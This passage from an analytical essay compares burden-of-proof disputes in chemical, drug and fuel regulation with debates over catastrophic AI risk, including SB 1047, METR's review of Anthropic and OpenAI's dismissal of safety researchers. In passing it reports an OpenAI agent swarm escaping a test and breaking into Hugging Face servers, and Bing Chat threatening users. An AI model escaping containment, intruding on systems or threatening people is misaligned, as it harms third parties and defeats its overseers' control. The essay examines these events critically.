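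The strong version dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, activists, scholars and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) reports that they called for precaution whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", without mentioning cost. They added that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". They complained that ordinary risk assessment gives new products the benefit of the doubt and leaves victims the difficult task of proving what harmed them.

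The Wingspread group did not say how strong a proponent's proof must be, although the effect of the burden depends on it. Suppose that whoever carries the burden must show that their claim is more than 95 per cent likely to be true. If critics carry it, regulators restrict a product only when the probability of harm is above 95 per cent. If the maker carries it, a 5 per cent probability of harm is enough for a restriction. Between those two levels, the outcome depends on who carries the burden. If the standard is instead "more likely than not", the threshold is 50 per cent in both cases, and the burden matters only when harm and safety are equally likely.

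Once somebody has studied a product, a regulator who knows *C*/*L*, the cost of a restriction divided by the cost of the harm, therefore needs no separate rule about the burden of proof. A 10 per cent threshold for restricting a product is the same as requiring its maker to show a 90 per cent probability that it is safe. For a product nobody has studied, the burden of proof determines who pays for the first study and whether sales continue in the meantime.

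### Medicines, pesticides and other chemicals

Since 1938, American drug makers have had to give the government evidence of safety, but at first they could start selling if officials did not object in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress made companies wait for approval and show in well-controlled studies that a drug works. Regulators still approve drugs with serious side effects if the benefits are large enough.

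The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. It bars a company from selling a chemical that it makes or imports in amounts of at least a tonne a year unless the company registers the chemical with data on its hazards. For most registered chemicals, the authorities must still show an unacceptable risk before restricting them. To continue using a listed substance of very high concern, a company must apply for permission and show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

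Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, chemicals already on the market could stay there unless the EPA found an unreasonable risk. Congress amended the law in 2016 to make the EPA review these chemicals. The agency must judge the risk without considering costs, as the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in a case about a paint-stripping solvent. If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict the chemical "to the extent necessary" to remove that risk.

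| Law | Who must supply the evidence | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| US drug law since 1962 | The maker | The drug stays off the market |
| REACH, registration | The maker or importer | Sales continue |
| REACH, authorisation | The company that wants to continue the use | The use must stop |
| US pesticide law | The maker, even after sales begin | The EPA may suspend the product |
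| US Toxic Substances Control Act, existing chemicals | Mainly the EPA, which can order tests | Sales continue |

REACH registration shows that a law can require companies to test their products without ruling against them whenever the results are unclear. The American chemicals law is more lenient toward old products than new ones. In *Inhance Technologies v. EPA*, a court ruled that the EPA could not call a forty-year-old manufacturing process a "new" use just because the agency had only recently discovered its risks. Long use is almost no evidence of safety unless people have looked for harm.

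### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. When the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in 1973, Ethyl and other companies argued that this wording required proof of actual harm. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the companies by two votes to one, but the full court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a law that lets officials act on a danger must let them act before anyone is hurt.

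Ethyl also argued that the harm had to be at least probable. Wright replied that danger combines probability with severity, so a small chance of a great harm can justify as much restriction as a large chance of a lesser one. He wrote that the risk needed was "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided", which is the *C*/*L* rule with the cost of the restriction held constant. He relied on a 1975 case in which a mining company had dumped waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. The judges found a danger based on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that swallowing the fibres causes cancer. But because the risk was uncertain, they gave the company a reasonable time to stop dumping.

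Ethyl's last argument was that regulators could restrict lead from gasoline only if it was dangerous by itself. Wright gave the example of a person whose food adds 30 micrograms of lead to every 100 grams of blood and whose air adds another 30. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total would be. He compared Ethyl's approach to asking what harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has swallowed fourteen. If regulators had to judge each source separately, they could hardly restrict any of them.

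The court left the burden of proof on the EPA, not Ethyl. The EPA had to find a significant risk and explain its reasoning, and Wright said the agency could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". He thought certainty would come too late, because everyone breathed some lead, which left no unexposed group for comparison, and nobody had yet lived a whole life at the levels of the time.

### The benzene case

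The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, tried to put the burden of proof on industry. Benzene, a chemical in gasoline and many solvents, causes leukaemia in workers exposed to high concentrations. OSHA treated every dose of a cancer-causing substance as unsafe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. In 1978 it cut the benzene limit from 10 parts per million to 1, without first finding that exposure at 10 posed a significant danger.

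The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, said that "safe" does not mean "risk-free" and that OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could act. He wrote that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapour might well be significant, while a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be. He did not require scientific certainty, and he allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the hard choice to the agency.

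OSHA could perhaps have met this test with the industry's own figures. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or 1 worker in 2,000, which is half the rate in Stevens's example of a risk that might be significant. But OSHA had rejected the estimate, saying it was impossible to calculate the benefits precisely. Justice Marshall, in dissent, agreed that even a rough figure would require assumptions that many doctors would find absurd. OSHA did estimate the risk later and adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

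Three justices also said that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was "more likely than not". The agency can pass this test for one chemical and fail it for another that is expected to kill more workers. If there is a 60 per cent chance that one chemical kills 1 worker in 1,000, the agency passes, with an expected toll of 0.6 per 1,000. If there is a 30 per cent chance that another kills 10 in 1,000, the agency fails, although the expected toll is 3. Wright's approach in the Ethyl case would treat the second chemical as the greater danger.

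### Massachusetts v. EPA

Government agencies, like companies, sometimes ask for more research before acting. Private groups asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the agency refused, partly because of scientific uncertainty. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the agency could decline only if it determined that these gases do not contribute to climate change or reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they do.

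The court, as quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter, said it was not enough for the EPA to point to doubts about "various features of climate change". If the uncertainty was so profound that the agency could not make a reasoned judgement about whether greenhouse gases contribute to global warming, "EPA must say so". An agency that is unsure how fast an ice sheet will melt, for example, may still know enough to decide whether carbon dioxide warms the planet.

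Justice Scalia, one of four dissenters, objected that the U.S. Supreme Court had left profound uncertainty as the only acceptable reason for delay. He was willing to assume that an agency with no reasonable basis for waiting must decide at once, but he thought there could be other good reasons to wait. His criticism is fair, since an agency might know enough to make a rough judgement and still do better to wait a year for a decisive study.

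### The methylene chloride ruling

Methylene chloride is a solvent used in paint strippers and other products. The Environmental Defense Fund (2020), an advocacy group, says paint stripping with it had killed dozens of people in recent years. In 2020 the EPA found that 47 of the chemical's 53 uses posed an unreasonable risk to health. In 2024 it banned 40 uses and put strict controls on the other 13, so the rule also covered the six uses it had earlier cleared.

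On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's methylene chloride rule. The same court had thrown out most of the agency's first asbestos ban in 1991. Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*, reports that the judges found errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence. They also rejected a challenge from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wanted stricter rules.

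*Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the judges objected to a single finding of risk for methylene chloride as a whole and said the EPA had to judge each use separately. They also questioned whether the agency had justified an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 parts per million, when OSHA allows 25. Judging each use separately makes sense because the same hazard poses different risks at different exposures, but it also means the EPA has to prove its case up to 53 times.

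The judges found too little evidence for the EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. In 2022 the EPA had given reasons to doubt that existing workplace rules protect everyone: OSHA's standards do not cover some workers, some employers ignore them, and OSHA itself calls many of its limits outdated. These reasons support some caution, but they don't show that nobody wears a respirator. Employers know much better than the agency what their workers wear, so a law could reasonably make them supply that evidence.

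### Risks on both sides

Strong versions of the precautionary principle require proof of safety before anything that might cause harm is allowed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that they give no guidance, because restrictions create risks too and would need the same proof.

The main replacement for lead in gasoline in the 1980s and 1990s was an additive called MTBE, which reduced the emissions that form smog. By the end of the 1990s, MTBE had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the United States (McGarity, *MTBE*, 2019). Regulators therefore need to ask what will replace a product, though this doesn't mean refiners should have kept using lead. Congress had addressed this problem in the Clean Air Act, which barred the EPA from prohibiting an additive without first finding that the likely substitute would be less dangerous. Wright thought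 this requirement did not apply to the 1973 rule, which only reduced the amount of lead.

Sometimes regulators can reduce both risks. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 US officials lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the cancer-causing compounds.

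Delayed medicines are a more serious problem, because patients can die while regulators wait for evidence. Suppose a regulator requires two-year trials of ten drugs, and nine of them would each save 500 lives a year. During the delay, 9,000 people die whom those drugs would have saved. If the tenth drug would have killed 20,000 people before doctors noticed, the trials save a net 11,000 lives. If it would have killed 5,000, the trials lead to a net 4,000 deaths. Regulators may also be too cautious because the victims of a bad drug can blame them, while few people learn that an unapproved drug would have saved them.

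Makers also cannot prove that a risk is zero, as J. F. Cole objected when defending leaded gasoline. If a company gives a drug to *n* people and nobody has a particular reaction, it can usually rule out only risks above about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases of liver failure is compatible with a risk of 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a risk of one in a million would take about 3 million people. A law that puts the burden of proof on makers therefore has to specify how small a risk they must rule out.

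### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The review that confirmed only four of 88 alleged false alarms depended heavily on its definitions. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) counted a case as a false positive only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist.

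Hansen and Tickner classify the other 84 cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. About a third were real risks. Critics had called acid rain harmless to American forests, for example, but it damaged spruce trees at high altitudes. In another third, including mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled. Other cases were alarms that no government had acted on, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. In the remaining cases, critics had considered only one of several risks, or a restriction would have replaced one risk with another.

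Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers had called some highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating disputed statistical links as known causes. The unsettled cases also make the total uncertain. If governments had acted in all of them and every one turned out to be harmless, the count would rise from 4 to about 33, or 38 per cent of the list.

We can learn little from the four confirmed cases about what would happen if makers had to prove safety first. In one, officials encouraged farmers to plant extra corn for fear of a blight, and in another they vaccinated people against swine flu, so neither case involved restricting a product. For saccharin, they required a warning label. Food irradiation, which kills germs in food, was the only case in which officials were slow to allow a useful technique. Other cases like it may have gone unnoticed, because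 few people complain about a product that never went on sale.

Acting on a false alarm can also be reasonable. The swine flu programme of 1976 cost $135 million, and the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had worked perfectly, a 3.5 per cent chance of another such pandemic would have justified the expense. Officials believed that a new strain of flu had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. But the programme led to some deaths, and officials gave little attention to one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the danger was clearer.

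### Which makers should carry the burden?

The best reason to make a company test its product is that the company controls much of the evidence. It knows the ingredients, owns the early test results and can often decide who studies them. In the 1920s Yandell Henderson turned down General Motors' invitation to study leaded gasoline because he objected to the company's control over publication. Needleman and Gee report that he lost his research contracts with the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil after he asked for proof of safety before sales.

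But a company that has to prove its product safe has a reason to make the evidence look good. The heart drugs that turned out to kill patients were sold under the 1962 drug law. It would be safer to have the company pay for the tests and let independent scientists design them and publish the results.

The maker also takes the profit, so it is fair for the maker to pay for the research. A company that expects to earn a lot can afford a large study, whereas its critics may have no money. This arrangement works less well for an old, cheap product that many companies sell, because no single company earns enough from it to pay for the tests. The companies could share the cost, or the government could pay.

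People who never agreed to an exposure have a stronger claim to protection than those who chose it. A patient can weigh a drug's side effects against the disease, but nobody could opt out of breathing lead in the street. Consent means little if the maker did not disclose the danger, as Clarence Borel's case showed. Irreversible harm is another reason to test before selling, because a later restriction cannot help people who have already inhaled enough asbestos to cause cancer.

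If a company has concealed unfavourable findings, regulators can reasonably assume that other missing results were also unfavourable unless the company shows otherwise. Regulators could fairly have assumed this about the asbestos companies after the Saranac tumours became known. This assumption can't replace testing before sale, because concealment usually becomes known only after years of exposure.

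Leaded gasoline in 1925 met all of these conditions except proven concealment of test results. Its makers controlled the research, expected large profits, and already knew that lead builds up in the body, and the whole population would breathe the exhaust. They should have had to pay for an independent study of street air and low-level poisoning before national sales began, with a stated level of risk that would keep the fuel off the market. A small change to a product that people can easily avoid needs much less proof if its effects would appear and pass quickly. In that case, it is reasonable to allow sales first and leave critics to show a problem.

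## Is calling catastrophic AI risk speculative the same defence?

Catastrophic artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass casualties or comparable harm, either through misuse or because people lose control of it. Some opponents of new AI rules call this risk speculative, which critics say is the more-research defence again. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, whereas leaded gasoline had already killed refinery workers when its makers asked for proof that it endangered the public.

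### The argument for waiting

Casper and colleagues reject the argument but quote several people who make it. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about SB 1047, a state bill on the most advanced AI models. They said there was "little scientific evidence" that such models would cause mass casualties. They conceded that the risks might justify one precaution, but said "current evidence suggests otherwise". Newsom vetoed the bill and said that policy must rest on empirical evidence.

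In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it meaningless to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at almost every mental task, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on 100 days can check the forecasts by counting how many of those days were wet, but there are no past cases against which to check a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe.

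The lack of data is a serious problem for the rule that regulators should restrict a product when the probability of harm exceeds *C*/*L*. Suppose a restriction costs 1 (*C*) and a catastrophe would cost 1,000 (*L*), so that the threshold is 0.1 per cent. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1 per cent would favour the restriction and one who puts it at 0.01 per cent would oppose it, but neither has a track record that shows whom to trust. If the imagined loss is large enough, almost any guess will justify almost any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not act on such estimates. But the lack of data equally undermines the claim that the risk is too small to matter.

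Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He wants governments to keep to the existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. In 2024 he wrote that the discussion of marginal risk still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". He has a financial interest in the answer, but how much risk AI adds is a good question. If 20 of every 1,000 attempts to break into a bank's computers succeed with ordinary software, and 25 succeed with an AI system's help, AI is responsible for only 5 of the 25 break-ins.

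But the size of the marginal risk depends on the starting point. Suppose each new model adds 5 successful break-ins. A company that compares each model only with the one before will report a small increase every time, even after eight models have tripled the original rate. Ethyl made much the same argument when it wanted a court to consider the lead from gasoline separately from all the other lead people absorbed. Casado's comparison avoids this mistake only if "existing computer systems" continues to mean the systems of 2024.

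Seventeen academics, including Narayanan, took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They thought "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of the risk, and proposed four research milestones, such as listing the risks and measuring the marginal risk of each. Casper and colleagues find the milestones easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them.

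By July 2025 the 17 academics, joined by three colleagues, had made more specific proposals. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about safety, and protect outside researchers from legal action. They also suggested deciding in advance which evidence should lead to which response. Cigarette companies offered much less in 1954, when they promised research without naming any result that would make them stop selling cigarettes.

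### The case for the comparison

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three unlabelled statements concern AI and which concern tobacco or fossil fuels. The AI statement comes from Lofgren's letter, and the others come from a cancer doctor who testified in 1965 and a physicist who wrote about climate in 1990. The statements sound alike, but this proves little, because R. A. Fisher and the cigarette companies also sounded alike even though only Fisher had a scientific objection worth answering.

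Casper and colleagues' evidence about the industry is more useful. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Nobody was harmed, but Microsoft never published a report explaining why the threats happened, and other developers could have learned from one. Companies also do much of the research on AI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference that year. Casper and colleagues add that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some time worked for a big technology company or received funding from one.

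Five of the 17 academics had business ties that their 2024 article did not mention. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. In 2025 the group published a list of its members' company ties, which readers should have had from the start. But the ties do not show that the five wanted to delay regulation. The article also called for a registry and incident reporting, which a company with something to hide would probably oppose.

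Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with AI. But they think it is a reason to adopt rules about how developers work, such as requirements to register large systems, let outsiders assess the risks and report incidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence. The rules require some paperwork, and a few companies will have to do more of it than regulators intended. A company that asks for more evidence while opposing these rules is in much the same position as the makers of leaded gasoline, who demanded data from their critics while controlling most of the research.

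After his veto, Newsom asked for expert advice on AI policy. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also drew on the histories of tobacco and oil. One of its examples is a 1980 booklet in which the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, promoted more fossil fuel use and played down the risk to the climate. Six months earlier, an engineer had told the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Two of the five academics with undisclosed ties, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, worked on the report, Li as one of its three leaders.

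Bommasani and colleagues go too far when they call the energy companies' internal evidence conclusive, since Exxon's memos expressed many doubts. But they are careful about AI companies, saying they do not mean to suggest that these have the motives of tobacco or oil companies. They argue that a company knows more about its product than anyone else does, so independent people need to be able to check its claims. These checks would be needed even if everyone at the company were honest, because honest people make mistakes about their own products.

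### Similarities and differences

| | Earlier cases | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Established harm | Lead and asbestos had already killed workers; climate change was still a forecast in 1977 | No past catastrophe to study |
| Private evidence | Company files contradicted public statements | Companies know more than outsiders and withhold some of it |
| Public denial | The makers themselves denied or doubted the harm | Some leading makers affirm the risk; some investors, politicians and academics doubt it |
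| Control of research | Makers paid for much of it and could suppress results | Makers control access to models and data, but some let outsiders publish conclusions |
| Who is exposed | Smokers and workers; for lead and climate change, everyone | Everyone, including people who never use AI |

AI differs most clearly from cigarettes in its lack of past casualties. By 1964 the US Surgeon General's committee had more than 30 studies of smoking and lung cancer, whereas AI experts are still arguing about forecasts. According to Bommasani and colleagues, some think that dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks are decades away, while others think that harm on the scale of a whole society could come within months. A sceptic who says that nobody has proved the risk is therefore right. Exxon's managers could say the same about warming in 1982, but the science behind that risk was much more mature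 than the science of AI is now, and Exxon's scientists could use physics to make forecasts with error bars that others could later check.

Some harms from AI are already well established. Bommasani and colleagues list bias, scams and sexual images made without the subject's consent among those with clear evidence. Yet Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, has dismissed action on discrimination by AI systems as "a solution in search of a problem".

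The other large difference is who expresses the doubt. Cigarette companies made the product, held the private evidence and denied the harm. In the dispute over AI, different people often fill these roles. Some companies that make advanced models also publicly warn about them. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The next month Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Philip Morris, by contrast, did not publish its 1961 list of carcinogens in smoke. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

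Many people who call the risk speculative don't sell AI and have no laboratory results to hide. Their doubts may be mistaken, but there is no reason to call them manufactured. Companies that warn about AI also have commercial interests. A product that might escape its makers' control sounds powerful, and strict rules can be harder on small competitors than on large ones.

None of this makes it reasonable to conclude that nobody should restrict AI yet. A professor with no stake in AI who draws that conclusion must still assume, as the cigarette companies did, that restrictions must wait for proof. The professor can therefore share the companies' reasoning without behaving as they did. But we cannot learn how dangerous AI is from the history of tobacco.

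AI most resembles leaded gasoline in who is exposed to the risk, because people cannot avoid a catastrophe by declining to use the product. The people who build AI would also be among the victims, but that is not enough reason to trust their judgement. Thomas Midgley kept promoting leaded gasoline after it had given him lead poisoning.

### Affirming the risk and continuing

A company that says its product might cause a catastrophe can no longer defend itself by saying that the harm is unproven, so it needs another reason to continue.

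A driver who tells his passengers that the brakes may fail and then drives on is more to blame than one who wrongly believes his brakes are sound, because he knows what he is risking. His passengers would still rather be told, since they can get out, just as Clarence Borel said he would have left the asbestos trade if he had been warned. Acknowledging a risk is better than denying it because it lets other people act, but it makes continuing harder to excuse. People who would suffer in an AI catastrophe cannot get out, so the warning helps them mainly if their governments respond to it.

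A company might argue that it should continue because others would build the same systems anyway, perhaps less carefully. This argument depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a company adds given that its competitors exist. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a report Anthropic published in August 2026, thezvi approves of the company for estimating both the total and the marginal risk from its models.

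Suppose five companies together create a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one stopped, its staff and customers would move to the other four, and the chance would fall only to 9.9 per cent. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing, but if all five stopped, most of the risk might disappear. This argument therefore supports a rule that binds all five, and Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down is consistent with it. A company that makes the argument but opposes any such rule needs to explain why.

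Many AI companies have also published safety frameworks that set out the capability levels at which the companies will take further precautions. These frameworks are more specific than Robert Kehoe's unenforceable promise to stop selling leaded gasoline, but a company that writes its own framework may also judge whether it has reached a threshold.

### Anthropic's redactions

METR, a California non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, looked into one of these judgements in 2026. From August to October its staff worked at Anthropic, where they studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code the company adopted. If AI helps to build its successors, new models may arrive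 faster and leave outsiders less time to examine each one.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. They guessed that about 80 per cent of the speed-up was due to AI.

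Readers cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

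Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy than the asbestos companies had. If the danger is that AI improves too quickly, publishing ways to speed it up could make it worse. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell which of the withheld details would have helped a competitor. An independent reviewer or a regulator could read the full evidence without publishing it, but the public would still have to trust whoever read it.

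METR worked on better terms than the Saranac Laboratory, whose asbestos results belonged to the companies that paid for them. METR took no payment from Anthropic, kept control of its conclusions, and had the right to say whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic could refuse requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged two pressures on its independence. It could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, and one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic.

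METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. According to Brinsa, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

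In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public statement did not contradict the private estimate, so it was not a lie by the test that Lee Raymond's claim about warming met. But it left out a doubt that readers would have wanted to know about. Cigarette companies exaggerated their doubts about harm and Anthropic omitted its doubt about a reassuring figure, but in both cases the public version was less worrying than the private one. The gap at Anthropic was far smaller, and it came to light within three months because the company had let outsiders read the private version.

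Anthropic also published findings unfavourable to itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic rated two of its four main risks as more serious than before, though neither above "low". The company also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous use.

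A report can disclose bad news and still contain weak reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. thezvi notes that a trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety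 organisation.

OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three safety researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was. On 9 October it called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

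The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, and the three say he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

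Outsiders cannot decide who is right without knowing what the three shared. A company has good reasons to protect some information, such as weaknesses in its security, and OpenAI had let METR investigate an embarrassing failure. But OpenAI could probably have described in more detail the rule the three broke without revealing any secrets.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, as the three said they feared in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is one person's account, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. If it is accurate, OpenAI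 could have made the published evidence more reassuring without anyone falsifying a result, much as drug companies did when they cancelled Robert Winkle's contracts and kept funding researchers whose methods suited them.

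## What counts as evidence of an AI catastrophe that has not happened?

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes from the largest AI models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, and let outside auditors check their risk assessments. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

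Opponents of SB 1047 objected that no such catastrophe had happened. In their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the technology trade association NetChoice and its allies called the harms "entirely theoretical" and said there were "no real-world examples" of people misusing these models to cause mass casualties. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that she supported protection against "demonstrable risks to public safety", but she asked the legislature to put the bill aside "for further study" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Twelve days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) contrasted the "speculative misuse" that the bill addressed with scams and fake pornography, which already had victims.

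Lofgren made a stronger argument when she pointed out that the bill relied on tests of whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but nobody had yet developed standard ones. Better tests could answer that objection before anyone dies in a catastrophe.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He wanted evidence about how AI's capabilities were developing, and he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

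### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose each new model has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, whatever happened with the others. The chance that *n* releases all turn out safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is the solution to

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The same limit applies to a drug trial in which nobody has a bad reaction.

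After 100 safe releases, the chance of catastrophe could still be as high as 3 per cent for each release. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 20 releases would be 46 per cent. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 safe releases. The limit is not an estimate of the risk, and someone may have other reasons to think the risk is tiny, but 100 safe releases are not enough to show that it is.

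The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say these successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes rule out only a risk above about 28 per cent per flight. (For so few trials, 3/*n* is slightly too high.)

Counting conversations with AI systems instead of releases lowers the limit on the risk from each one, because there have been far more conversations, but it does not rule out catastrophes in future use. After a billion safe conversations, the limit is 3 in a billion per conversation. At that level of risk, another billion conversations would cause three catastrophes on average. The average would also be three after a longer or shorter clean record, if people then used AI as much again.

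New models also differ from old ones, so the record of past releases can mislead. Suppose the first model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and the chance doubles with each release. There would be a 97 per cent chance that none of the first eight releases causes a catastrophe, but the twelfth alone would have a 20 per cent chance of causing one. The record could also overstate the risk, because better safeguards may make later models safer.

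### Evidence short of a catastrophe

Developers can test whether a model has knowledge or skills that a catastrophe would require. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. This result is a reason for concern, but it does not show that a novice could use the model to make a biological weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory work. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted the government to control the physical tools needed to make such weapons instead.

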